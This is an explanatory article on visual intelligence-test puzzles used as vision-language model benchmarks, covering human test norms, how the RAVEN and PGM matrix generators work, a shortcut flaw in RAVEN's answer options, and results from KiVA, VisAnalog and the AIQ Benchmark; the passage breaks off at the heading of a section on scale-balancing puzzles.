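# Visual intelligence-test puzzles as benchmarks for vision-language models

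## What are these puzzles, and why are AI models given them?

Psychologists have long used picture puzzles in intelligence tests. A test-taker might work out which figure belongs in the empty cell of a grid, or what would balance a pair of scales. In recent years AI researchers have begun giving the same kinds of puzzle to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models include OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Five puzzle formats come up most often, and nearly all of them come directly from tests for people.

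### The five formats

The best known is the matrix puzzle, a grid of figures with one cell missing. The solver fills the gap by finding the rules that run along the rows and columns. In a very easy puzzle, the top row shows a green square and then a red triangle, and the bottom row shows a green square and then a question mark. The answer is a red triangle. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate Matrix Reasoning, a subtest of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, fourth edition (WAIS-IV). The format is much older. John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed Raven's Progressive Matrices in 1936, and Raven published the test in 1938 as 60 puzzles in five sets of twelve, which get steadily harder within each set. The test spread quickly because it needs no reading or writing, and from 1942 every entrant to the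 British armed forces took a 20-minute version. The current edition, Raven's 2, still has 60 puzzles and suits people aged 4 to 69, according to *When Attention Fails Memory*, an April 2026 study that used it.

A visual analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to what?", with pictures in place of words. If a large circle goes with a small circle, then a large star goes with a small star. The format is close to a matrix puzzle, since A and B can go in the top row of a two-by-two grid and C below A, leaving an empty cell for the answer.

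In a scale-balancing puzzle, the solver uses balanced scales to work out the relative weights of some shapes, then chooses shapes to balance another scale. For example, if two blue squares balance one red triangle, the solver should choose four blue squares to balance two red triangles. The human version is Figure Weights, a subtest that was new in the *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, according to Canivez's (2010) review of the test.

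In an odd-one-out puzzle, all but one of the figures share a property. For example, five arrows might point up and one might point left. The Culture Fair Intelligence Test, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell created in 1949, includes a subtest of this kind. A more recent version is Odd-Item Out, a subtest of the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales, a test for ages 3 to 94. Each card shows five to seven pictures, and the shared property changes from item to item. It may be colour, shape, orientation or category, as *The Relationship between Executive Functions, Working Memory, and Intelligence in Kindergarten Children* explains. Reynolds and Kamphaus (2009), who created the scales, describe the task as a reverse analogy in *Development and Application of the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales (RIAS)*. The solver still has to find a relation between pictures, but then picks the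 picture that breaks it instead of the one that continues it.

The last type is the missing-part puzzle, a picture with an essential element removed. For example, a woman stands next to a sign that casts a shadow, but her own shadow is missing. The solver should answer "her shadow". Two human tests use this format, as Picture Completion in the WAIS-IV and as What's Missing? in the Reynolds scales. In the Reynolds version, children can also answer by pointing, so a child who notices what is missing but can't name it still gets credit.

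Publishers keep revising these tests, and some puzzle formats have lasted better than others. Figure Weights was a supplemental subtest in the 2008 edition of the Wechsler scale and is a primary one in the 2024 edition, while Picture Completion is no longer listed, according to *WAIS–IV vs. WAIS-5*, a comparison sheet from the publisher, Pearson. The latest version of the Reynolds scales still has both picture subtests in its core battery, according to *RIAS-2 NU*, a web page from its publisher, PAR.

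### What the puzzles measure in people

Most of these formats are meant to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Cattell introduced the idea in 1943, along with crystallized intelligence, which draws on what a person has already learned. Completing an unfamiliar pattern of squares and triangles tests fluid intelligence, while defining the word "investiture" tests crystallized intelligence, because someone who has never seen the word can't work out its meaning by reasoning. Researchers commonly treat Raven's matrices as the standard measure of fluid intelligence, and the kindergarten study used Odd-Item Out for the same purpose.

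Missing-part puzzles fit this description less well. According to Pearson's *Test Framework and Revisions*, Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights measure fluid reasoning, but Picture Completion measures visual perception. That seems right, because a solver has to know how shadows behave to notice that one is missing, and the hard part is often spotting the gap at all. Reynolds and Kamphaus put more weight on reasoning in their own version, where the solver must understand what the picture shows and separate its essential parts from its inessential ones. A benchmark that mixes the formats therefore probably measures more than one ability.

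### How a human test turns answers into a score

A score of 15 out of 26 is hard to interpret without knowing how other people do. Test publishers therefore collect norms, which are the distribution of scores in a representative human sample, and compare each person's score with them. Canivez reports that the WAIS-IV norms come from 2,200 people, whom the publisher chose to match the US census on age, sex, race or ethnicity, education and region. The norms for the original Reynolds scales come from 2,438 people in 41 states. Norms are specific to a population as well as a test, so the German edition of the Reynolds scales has its own, from 2,145 people in Germany and Switzerland, according to *Measurement Invariance and Latent Mean Differences in the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales*.

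On the Wechsler scale, the examiner first converts the points a person earned on each subtest into a scaled score for their age group. Scaled scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. (Standard deviation measures spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) The examiner then adds the scaled scores of related subtests and converts the sum into an index score, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. For example, the Perceptual Reasoning Index combines three subtests that use pictures or blocks. IQ uses the same scale as the index scores and runs from 40 to 160 on the WAIS-IV.

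A percentile also expresses this standing, as the percentage of the norm group that a person equals or beats. The three kinds of score correspond as follows.

| Distance from the mean | Subtest scaled score | Index score | Percentile (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 1 | 55 | 0.1 |
| 2 below | 4 | 70 | 2 |
| 1 below | 7 | 85 | 16 |
| At the mean | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 above | 13 | 115 | 84 |
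| 2 above | 16 | 130 | 98 |
| 3 above | 19 | 145 | 99.9 |

Researchers can score a model's answers using the same norm tables. In their 2024 study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues turned WAIS-IV items into prompts. Clinical psychologists trained on the test scored the replies, and the researchers applied the norms for people aged 25 to 29. They had to replace Block Design, which requires arranging real cubes, with Figure Weights. It is disputed whether these norms are meaningful for a model.

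### What happens when a model takes the test

According to *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a vision-language model has three main parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Typically the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, calls these lists visual tokens, after the tokens (words or pieces of words) into which a language model divides text. The projector converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and question together and writes an answer. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages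 neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain. If a three-by-three matrix and its eight answer options filled such an image evenly, each cell or option would get about fifteen tokens.

Most current benchmarks test models zero-shot, meaning that the model gets the question without solved examples or any training on that kind of puzzle. *VRIQ* (2026) points out that researchers used earlier collections of matrix puzzles, such as PGM (2018) and RAVEN (2019), mainly with models they had trained on the task itself. A model that has practised on thousands of matrices may have learned how one puzzle generator works rather than how to solve new problems. Zero-shot testing is closer to the position of a person seeing the test for the first time, although human examinees usually get a practice item. The 2024 Wechsler study kept the manual's examples in its prompts for that reason.

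Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can also score points by luck. Chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 25% with four options, 20% with five, and 12.5% with eight. Luck matters more on a short test. Someone guessing on 45 five-option items will get 9 right on average, but anything from 4 to 14 would be unremarkable, and 14 is 31%. A score in the low 30% range on such a test is therefore weak evidence of any ability. The original form of Picture Completion has no options, so blind guessing scores almost nothing.

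### Why researchers use these formats on models

These puzzles are attractive mainly because they contain so few words. Language models are very good with text, so a benchmark that puts most of the problem into the wording may test that skill again. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) criticizes MMMU and MathVista, two widely used collections of questions with images, for presenting their problems largely in natural language, which makes it hard to separate visual reasoning from skill with words. In a matrix puzzle, the text can be one sentence asking which option replaces the question mark, and everything else is in the picture. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, likewise describes abstract visual tasks as a way to limit language-based shortcuts.

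The puzzles also require little knowledge. A model that fails a chemistry question about a diagram may have misread the diagram, reasoned badly or not known the chemistry. Using squares and triangles mostly rules out lack of knowledge as an explanation, except in missing-part puzzles, as the shadow example shows.

The puzzles are also easy to mark. Each has one correct answer, so a short program can grade thousands of replies without a human or second AI model having to judge explanations. When a program generates the puzzles too, it supplies the correct answers and can make a practically unlimited number of new puzzles.

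Finally, people have taken these tests, so a model's score can be compared with theirs. Some tests, such as the Wechsler scale, have full norms, but more often the comparison is with a simple average. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives models 140 items from RAVEN, each with eight options, and cites a human average of 81.4% for that dataset. A model that scored 50% would be at four times chance level but still far below the human average.

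### Floors, ceilings and the AIQ Benchmark

Tests made for people have a limited range because their makers designed them to tell people apart. If every test-taker gets nearly everything right, the test has a ceiling effect, meaning it can't show who is better or whether anyone has improved. A test has a floor effect when everyone gets nearly everything wrong, so a small improvement may not change the score.

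*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports WAIS-IV results for six models from 2024. Most scored around the 99th percentile on the verbal and memory parts and below the 1st on perceptual reasoning. The high-scoring parts can be too easy to measure a model's limits. In Digit Span, for example, the person repeats a string of at most nine digits, which a language model can easily copy.

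The researchers, from Google DeepMind, Google Research and the University of Washington, built a broader test in response. Their Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, published in May 2026, has 428 new multiple-choice items across nine subtests.

| Area | Subtest | Items | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Vocabulary | 184 | Choose the definition of a word |
| Verbal | Algebraic Reasoning (text) | 39 | Solve a scale-balancing puzzle described in words |
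| Working memory | Numeric Attention | 18 | Find the identical string of digits |
| Working memory | Numeric Manipulation | 18 | Find the string in reverse order |
| Working memory | Numeric Sequencing | 18 | Find the string in ascending order |
| Working memory | Alphanumeric Sequencing | 18 | Find the string with numbers first, then letters, each in order |
| Visual-perceptual | Pattern Completion | 45 | Solve a matrix-style puzzle |
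| Visual-perceptual | Algebraic Reasoning (image) | 39 | Solve a scale-balancing puzzle from a drawing |
| Visual-perceptual | Anomaly Detection | 49 | Say what is missing from a picture |

The memory subtests show the wider range most clearly, with strings from 2 to 1,600 characters long. The three visual-perceptual subtests are based on Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights and Picture Completion. They have easy items for weak models and harder rules, more scales or subtler gaps for strong ones. There is no odd-one-out subtest. The visual-perceptual subtests make up 133 of the 428 items, or 31%, while Vocabulary alone accounts for 43%. An average over all items would therefore depend more on words than on pictures, so the subtest scores are more useful.

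The drawback of AIQ's wider range is that its scores have no human comparison group. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret them against the scores of other models, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference, so the benchmark can show that one model beats another but not where either would stand among people. Scores on several subtests are already levelling off, and the researchers say the benchmark will need new items and fresh norms to measure further progress.

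## How are matrix and analogy puzzles built?

Raven designed each of his matrices by hand. This is slow work, because test makers try out new puzzles on people and may discard up to half of them, according to Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. In 1986 two researchers, Hornke and Habon, turned the job into a fixed procedure and hired university students to follow it, picking at random from a short list of choices at each step. The students produced 648 puzzles. Computer programs later took over, and demand rose from hundreds of puzzles to millions once AI researchers began training neural networks on them. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples, usually a great many of them.)

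### Generating a matrix step by step

RAVEN, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, is one of the most influential sets of computer-generated matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three matrix with eight answer options. Yang and Kunda read the source code of the program that generates the puzzles, and their account can be summarized in four steps.

1. The program chooses one of seven layouts for the panels, which are the cells of the matrix. A panel can hold a single shape in the centre, a two-by-two or three-by-three grid of shapes, two shapes side by side, one shape above another, one shape inside another, or a two-by-two grid inside a larger shape.
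2. It assigns a rule to each attribute of the shapes. The attributes are type (triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon or circle), size, colour, and either number or position. Number and position never have separate rules in the same puzzle, because the two rules could conflict.
3. It picks values that obey the rules and draws the nine panels. The bottom-right panel becomes the correct answer, and a question mark takes its place.
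4. It adds seven distractors, which are the wrong answer options.

A puzzle therefore has four simple rules. In layouts with two parts, such as one shape inside another, each part has its own set.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays the same | Size 4, 4, 4 |
| Progression | The value rises or falls by a fixed step | 2, 3, 4 shapes |
| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or difference of the first two | Shade 2, 5, 7 |
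| Distribute three | Every row has the same three values in a different order | Triangle, square, circle, then square, circle, triangle |

Most of the rules come from a 1990 study of Raven's advanced test by the psychologists Carpenter, Just and Shell. Zhang and colleagues added the arithmetic rule. In RAVEN, all the rules apply along the rows, so a solver can ignore the columns.

### A worked example

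Suppose the program picks the three-by-three grid, in which each panel can hold one to nine shapes. It assigns the progression rule to number, distribute-three to type, constant to size and arithmetic to colour. Sizes run from 1 to 6, and shades of grey from 0 (white) to 9 (black). The matrix might look like this.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 triangle, size 2, shade 1 | 2 squares, size 2, shade 2 | 3 circles, size 2, shade 3 |
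| Middle row | 2 squares, size 5, shade 4 | 3 circles, size 5, shade 1 | 4 triangles, size 5, shade 5 |
| Bottom row | 4 circles, size 4, shade 2 | 5 triangles, size 4, shade 5 | ? |

The number of shapes goes up by one along each row, so the missing panel has six. Each row has one panel each of triangles, squares and circles, and the bottom row is missing the squares. Size doesn't change within a row, so the squares are size 4. The third shade in each row is the sum of the first two, so the missing shade is 2 + 5 = 7. The answer is six squares of size 4 and shade 7.

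A solver needs more than the top row to find the rules. The shades in that row are 1, 2 and 3, which could be a progression or a sum. The middle row has shades 4, 1 and 5, which rules out the progression. The numbers of shapes in the top row are also 1, 2 and 3, but the middle row has 2, 3 and 4 shapes, which rules out the sum. The solver also has to ignore features that vary at random, such as the angle of each shape.

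Strictly speaking, no matrix has only one possible answer, because someone could invent a complicated rule to justify any of the options. As Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, the solver has to find the option with the simplest justification.

### A flaw in the answer options

RAVEN's program makes each of the seven distractors by changing one attribute of the correct answer. There are only a few attributes, so it has to change some of them in more than one distractor. The options for the puzzle above might be as follows.

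| Option | Number | Type | Size | Shade | What differs from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Square | 4 | 3 | Shade |
| B | 5 | Square | 4 | 7 | Number |
| C | 6 | Triangle | 4 | 7 | Type |
| D | 6 | Square | 2 | 7 | Size |
| E | 6 | Square | 4 | 7 | Nothing (correct) |
| F | 8 | Square | 4 | 7 | Number |
| G | 6 | Square | 4 | 9 | Shade |
| H | 6 | Circle | 4 | 7 | Type |

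The puzzle is designed this way so that a solver needs every rule to be sure of the answer. Someone who misses the shade rule, for example, can't choose between A, E and G.

Unfortunately, a solver can also find the answer by comparing the options with each other, without looking at the matrix. Six of the eight options have six shapes, six have squares, seven have size 4, and six have shade 7. Combining the most common value of each attribute gives six squares of size 4 and shade 7, which is option E. This works because the program made the other options by altering the correct answer, so they resemble it more than they resemble each other.

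Researchers can check for this problem with a context-blind test, in which they train a network on the answer options without the matrix. If the options don't reveal the answer, the network should score about 12.5%, the chance level. In 2021 two teams, Hu and colleagues and Benny and colleagues, separately reported that networks scored from just over 70% to more than 90% on RAVEN this way. Yang and Kunda add that some networks did even better without the matrix than with it. The networks learned this shortcut from the training examples because it was an easier way to get the right answers than learning the rules. A high score on the original RAVEN is therefore poor evidence that a trained network can reason about matrices.

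Hu and colleagues kept the matrices but replaced the answer options, and called the result Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN. Their program picks three attributes and one wrong value for each. It makes every combination of right and wrong values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. In the example, it might pick number (6 or 5), type (square or circle) and shade (7 or 3). The options would be six squares, six circles, five squares and five circles, each in shade 7 and in shade 3, and all in size 4. Every value that varies appears in exactly four options, so a solver has no most common value to pick.

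Benny and colleagues' version, RAVEN-FAIR, is less regular. The program starts with the correct answer and changes one attribute to make a second option. It then repeatedly picks an existing option at random and changes one of its attributes to make another, until there are eight. When researchers trained two networks on the new options alone, accuracy fell below 20%. Yang and Kunda consider accuracy a little above chance (12.5%) acceptable, because distractors have to resemble the right answer to be tempting. They suspect that RAVEN-FAIR still gives slight clues to the answer over many puzzles, since the option with the most near-copies is more likely than the others to be correct.

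The way I-RAVEN balances its answer options affects how a score should be interpreted. All eight options in the example are size 4, so a solver no longer needs the size rule. Each of the other three rules halves the number of possible answers, from eight to four to two to one. A model that always finds two of these rules and guesses between the two remaining options will average 50%, the same score as a model that fully solves half of the puzzles and gets the rest wrong.

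Tests for humans already used balanced answer options. IMak, a free program that Blum and Holling released in 2018, makes the options for its three-rule puzzles in the same way. It also adds "no correct answer" and "I don't know", which encourages people to work out the answer rather than eliminate options.

Some researchers still use the original RAVEN. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, for example, takes 20 puzzles from each layout. The models it tests were not trained on the puzzles, so they are less likely than the networks of 2021 to have learned the shortcut. But a model could still benefit from the shortcut by carefully comparing the answer options.

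### Testing networks on new combinations of rules

The other influential set, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), came out a year before RAVEN. Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind made 1.2 million puzzles for training and 200,000 for testing. Each also has a three-by-three matrix and eight options. A program builds each matrix from one to four triples, each combining a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, the triple "progression, shape, colour" means the shapes get steadily darker or lighter. The objects are shapes and lines, which can overlap, and the rules can run along rows or columns. Attributes without a rule either stay the same or vary at random to distract the solver.

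PGM has progressions and a version of distribute three, but uses logical relations in place of RAVEN's sums. Suppose, for example, that the first panel in a row has shapes at the top left and in the centre, and the second has shapes in the centre and at the bottom right. Under OR, the third panel has a shape wherever either of the others does, so it has shapes in all three positions. Under AND, it has only the centre shape, which the first two panels share. Under XOR, it has the top-left and bottom-right shapes, because each appears in just one of the first two panels.

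Only 29 triples are possible, since some combinations make no sense. With so few, Barrett and colleagues could control exactly which ones a network trained on. They could leave a triple out of the training puzzles and put it in every test puzzle. A network that had only memorised the training combinations would fail, while one that had learned what "progression" means should be able to apply it in the unfamiliar triple.

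The researchers first tested several networks on puzzles of the same kinds as in training. A simple convolutional network, a common design for recognising objects in photographs, scored 33.0%. ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, scored 42.0%. Their own design, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), scored highest at 62.6%. WReN adds each answer option in turn to the matrix's eight panels, compares the nine panels in pairs and combines the comparisons into a score. It then picks the option with the highest score. A context-blind version of ResNet-50 scored 22.4%, so PGM's answer options alone also contain some clues to the correct answer, though much weaker ones than RAVEN's.

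WReN was less accurate when the test puzzles contained something absent from its training puzzles. In the table, the middle column gives its accuracy on unseen puzzles of the kinds it was trained on, and the last column gives its accuracy on the new kind.

| What was new in the test puzzles | Practised kinds (%) | New kind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Shades and sizes in between the practised ones | 79.0 | 64.4 |
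| Familiar triples in new pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 |
| Familiar attributes in new pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Triples missing from training | 63.4 | 19.0 |
| Shades and sizes beyond the practised range | 69.3 | 17.2 |
| A rule on the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 |
| A rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 |

The rows differ in puzzle difficulty, so the fair comparison is between the two figures in each row. WReN did fairly well on in-between values and kept some of its ability when familiar rules appeared in new pairs. It scored at or near chance when a rule applied to an attribute that had never had one in training. As Barrett and colleagues note, a person who can spot a pattern in the colour of lines would almost certainly spot it in the colour of shapes. They suggest that the network's failure on values outside the training range may be partly perceptual, because it had never had to process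 panels with such values.

Training WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as well as choose an answer, raised its accuracy from 62.6% to 76.9% on the kinds of puzzle it had trained on, and from 41.9% to 56.3% on new pairs of triples. On triples missing from training, accuracy rose only from 19.0% to 20.1%. Naming the parts apparently helped the network recombine rules it had learned, but didn't help it apply them to new attributes.

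### What the early networks achieved

In 2017, before PGM, Hoshen and Werman trained a simple network to choose the next picture in a sequence, such as a triangle turning by the same angle each time, and it got 97% right. The same type of network scored 33% on PGM. In *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020), Stabinger, Peer and colleagues suspect that the network did well on the earlier task because the pictures were similar enough to memorise or contained accidental regularities like those in RAVEN's options.

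They also point out that these networks received each panel and each option as a separate picture, so they never had to find the cells of the matrix. A vision-language model often gets the whole puzzle as one image, as in the neuropsychological study, and has to work out which parts are the matrix and which are the options.

By 2020, Spratley and colleagues had built convolutional networks that performed well on both PGM and RAVEN, although earlier studies had concluded that such networks were unsuited to the task. Yang and Kunda think the new networks succeeded because they processed each panel separately before comparing the panels. Progress was slower on V-PROM, a 2019 set of matrices made from photographs, where the best network scored 61%, compared with 78% for people.

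Even a good score on PGM is weak evidence of fluid intelligence. In an informal trial with 18 PGM puzzles, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often got every puzzle wrong. Yang and Kunda comment that one would expect this from a test of learned knowledge. The networks had more practice than any person, having trained on over a million puzzles from a single generator.

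### More varied rules in AIQ Pattern Completion

Pattern Completion, the matrix subtest of the AIQ Benchmark, has only 45 five-option puzzles but uses a wider range of rules. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues first analysed the logic of the matrices in the WAIS-IV and Raven's test. They then kept some familiar structures, such as two-by-two progressions, and used a program to generate new figures with more complex rules.

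Some of these rules are mathematical. In a doubling rule, a row might have 3, 6 and then 12 dots, so a solver who expects a fixed step will wrongly choose 9. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each number is the sum of the two before it. In a single row of three panels, a Fibonacci rule would look the same as RAVEN's arithmetic rule. If the sequence continued from one row to the next, a solver would have to read the whole matrix as a single line.

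Other rules combine several changes. For example, a figure might make a quarter turn and change colour at each step, so the solver has to track both. Some puzzles have complex figure-ground relationships, where part of the difficulty is deciding which areas are the figure and which are the background.

These rules make the subtest harder to prepare for than RAVEN or PGM, which use only a short list of rules. However, the Fibonacci sequence is famous, and someone who recognises it needs less reasoning than someone who has to discover it. A puzzle that uses it therefore partly measures knowledge, which language models have a lot of. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also don't report a context-blind test, so it isn't clear whether a model could beat the 20% chance level by looking only at the answer options.

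### Visual analogies

A visual analogy can be laid out as a small matrix. According to Yang and Kunda, however, the rows of a matrix usually contain similar figures, while an interesting analogy connects things that look quite different. The solver of such an analogy has to separate the relation from the objects that show it.

Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KiVA*, built a test of this kind from pictures of toys and household objects. A test-taker sees an object before and after a change, then sees a new object and chooses which of three pictures shows the same change. There are five kinds of change:

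- colour, where the object turns red, green or blue
- size, where it doubles or halves in height and width
- number, where one or two objects appear or disappear
- rotation, by 90 or 180 degrees
- reflection, from left to right or top to bottom.

KiVA is meant to test a more basic ability than Raven's matrices, which the paper says children can't solve before the age of six. It has 1,400 object transformations that three-year-olds can handle. A harder set for adults has another 2,900, with changes such as multiplying the number of objects by three. In the adult set, the new object also starts with a different colour, size, orientation or number from the one in the example, so the solver can't just copy the final picture.

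KiVA splits each analogy into three questions. Test-takers first identify what changed, for example size or number. Those who get it right then say how it changed, for example "one more object". Finally, all test-takers apply the change to a new object. Chance is 25% for the first question and about 33% for the other two, not counting an extra "doesn't apply" option.

Adults were nearly perfect on all three questions, and children aged three to five were well above chance. The four models, GPT-o1, GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, could usually say what had changed, but they were worse at saying how it had changed and worst at applying the change. GPT-o1 was the strongest model and came close to adults on colour even in the harder set, but it did worse than the children on number and reflection. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported a change every time the researchers showed them a pair in which nothing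 had changed.

The comparison with children rests on a small sample of 42, who each did ten puzzles, giving 84 answers for each kind of change. People also did a practice puzzle with feedback, and those who failed it three times didn't take part. That probably doesn't explain the gap between people and the models, because giving the models two solved examples didn't improve their scores. Asking them to check their answers or to write instructions for themselves didn't help either.

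*VISANALOG* (Li, Chickering and colleagues, May 2026) tests longer chains of changes. It starts with two unrelated photographs, A and C. A program applies the same edits to both, turning A into B and C into D. The model receives only A, B and C, and has to infer D to answer a multiple-choice question about it. In one example, C shows an aircraft with large text on its side, and the question is about the colour, orientation and position of that text in D.

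The program can zoom in on the centre of the picture, swap two of its quarters, rotate it, flip it, or shift its colours. Each question uses one to four different edits in a fixed order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, with distractors that match likely mistakes, such as forgetting one edit. Two people then had to agree that the edits could be identified from A and B and that the question had one right answer. Finally, the researchers removed questions that neither of two open models could answer even when shown D, which left 617 questions.

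| Solver | 1 edit (%) | 2 edits (%) | 3 edits (%) | 4 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-o3 | 77 | 66 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 50 | 48 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 60 | 52 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58 | 34 | 29 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52 | 40 | 43 | 52 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51 | 32 | 22 | 27 |

Guessing would score 25%. Most models did reasonably well with one edit but were close to guessing with four. Oddly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best on the longest chains. It was one of the two models used to filter the questions, which may have favoured it.

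The results for four edits are imprecise, as the unrounded percentages imply that there were only 75 questions, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. The human figures are even less precise. Two people answered ten questions of each length and settled their disagreements, so a score of 90% means one mistake. They also knew which kinds of edit were possible. Newer models have since replaced all six in the table, so the scores are more useful for showing where such models went wrong than for judging what AI can do now.

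To find out where the models went wrong, Li and colleagues varied how much help they gave them. When the models could see D, accuracy was often above 80%, so most of the questions were readable. When they saw C instead, accuracy was around or below chance, so the original photograph and general knowledge weren't enough to answer the questions. In an intermediate condition, two of the models saw C and a list of the exact edits, so they still had to apply the relation but didn't have to infer it.

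A model's gain from being told the edits measures how hard the relation is to infer, and its further gain from seeing D measures how hard the relation is to apply.

| Model | Edits | From A, B and C (%) | From C and the list of edits (%) | Inference gap (points) | Application gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| | 2 | 32.1 | 70.4 | 38.4 | 8.8 |
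| | 3 | 21.7 | 62.4 | 40.8 | 15.3 |
| | 4 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| | 2 | 34.0 | 67.9 | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| | 3 | 29.3 | 61.8 | 32.5 | 6.4 |
| | 4 | 30.7 | 52.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that inferring the relation is the main difficulty. That is clearly right for chains of up to three edits, but with four, the inference and application gaps are equal for InternVL and not far apart for Qwen. The inference gap may be misleadingly small at four edits, because both models scored close to chance when they had to work out the edits themselves, so their scores couldn't fall much further. The growth in the application gap is easier to interpret. Even with a complete list of the edits, the models were worse at predicting the result of four edits than of one.

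In KiVA, by contrast, applying the change seems to be the hardest part. Models still failed on number, rotation and reflection when Yiu and colleagues told them the correct change in words. The two tests used different models, but they also differ in how difficult it is to infer the rule. KiVA offers three possible answers to its question about how an object changed, so a model only has to recognise the right one. VisAnalog offers no such list, so a model has to find the whole sequence of edits itself and has many more chances to fail before it gets to the second photograph.

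## How do scale-balancing puzzles work, and does it matter whether they are drawn or described?

Scale-balancing puzzles all use the same rule, that the two sides of a balanced scale weigh the same. The solver has to work out what follows from this rule, whereas in a matrix or an analogy the solver has to find the rule.

Scale-balancing puzzles descend from the balance-beam tasks of the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which the solver often had to consider each weight's distance from the pivot as well as how heavy it was. *Visual Puzzles, Figure Weights, and Cancellation* (McCrea and Robinson, 2011) explains that Figure Weights, the Wechsler subtest, ignores distance and uses only coloured shapes. It also reports that, of all 15 WAIS-IV subtests, Figure Weights has the highest loading (0.78) on the general factor, a statistical measure of what mental tests have in common. A loading of 1 would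 mean that a subtest measured nothing else. So in people, Figure Weights is one of the better single indicators of general ability.

### Solving a hard item

A solver can treat each balanced scale as a linear equation, in which the unknowns are the weights of the shapes. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues give this example of a hard item from the AIQ Benchmark:

- 3 hearts balance 1 rectangle and 1 triangle
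- 2 rectangles balance 2 squares and 1 heart
- 3 squares balance 1 heart and 1 triangle.

The question is what balances 5 rectangles. If H, R, S and T are the weights of a heart, rectangle, square and triangle, the equations are 3H = R + T, 2R = 2S + H and 3S = H + T. Solving them takes three steps.

1. The first equation gives T = 3H − R.
2. Putting this into the third gives 3S = 4H − R, so R = 4H − 3S.
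3. Putting that into the second gives 8H − 6S = 2S + H, so 7H = 8S.

A heart and a square therefore have weights in the ratio 8 to 7. If a heart weighs 8, then a square weighs 7, a rectangle weighs 32 − 21 = 11 and a triangle weighs 24 − 11 = 13. Five rectangles weigh 55, and only option A matches.

| Option | Shapes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hearts and 3 triangles | 16 + 39 = 55 |
| B | 5 squares | 35 |
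| C | 5 squares and 1 triangle | 35 + 13 = 48 |
| D | 2 squares and 1 triangle | 14 + 13 = 27 |
| E | 4 hearts | 32 |

A test-taker could also find the answer by elimination, because all the wrong options are too light. For example, two rectangles weigh as much as two squares plus a heart, so a rectangle must be heavier than a square, and five squares can't balance five rectangles. Slightly longer arguments rule out C, D and E.

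Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call these systems "underdetermined", meaning that they have more unknowns (here, four) than equations (three). The scales fix the ratios between the shapes' weights but not the weights themselves, since every scale would still balance if every shape became twice as heavy. The ratios are enough to find the answer.

A solver can find the answer without working out any weights. Combining one copy of the first scale, three of the second and two of the third puts 3 hearts, 6 rectangles and 6 squares on the left, and 5 hearts, 1 rectangle, 6 squares and 3 triangles on the right. Removing equal numbers of each shape from both sides leaves 5 rectangles on the left, and 2 hearts and 3 triangles on the right. The solver needs all three scales, because if any one were missing, even the ratios between the weights would be uncertain and the puzzle would have no definite answer.

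The researchers say that underdetermined systems require "high-level deduction rather than straightforward substitution". That seems wrong, because the three steps above are straightforward substitution. Their easy example, in which 3 triangles balance 3 crosses and the solver has to balance 1 triangle, is underdetermined too. Any balance puzzle that doesn't state a weight is underdetermined, so this can't be what makes the hard items hard. The number of shapes and the number of steps are more likely causes.

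### The two versions in AIQ

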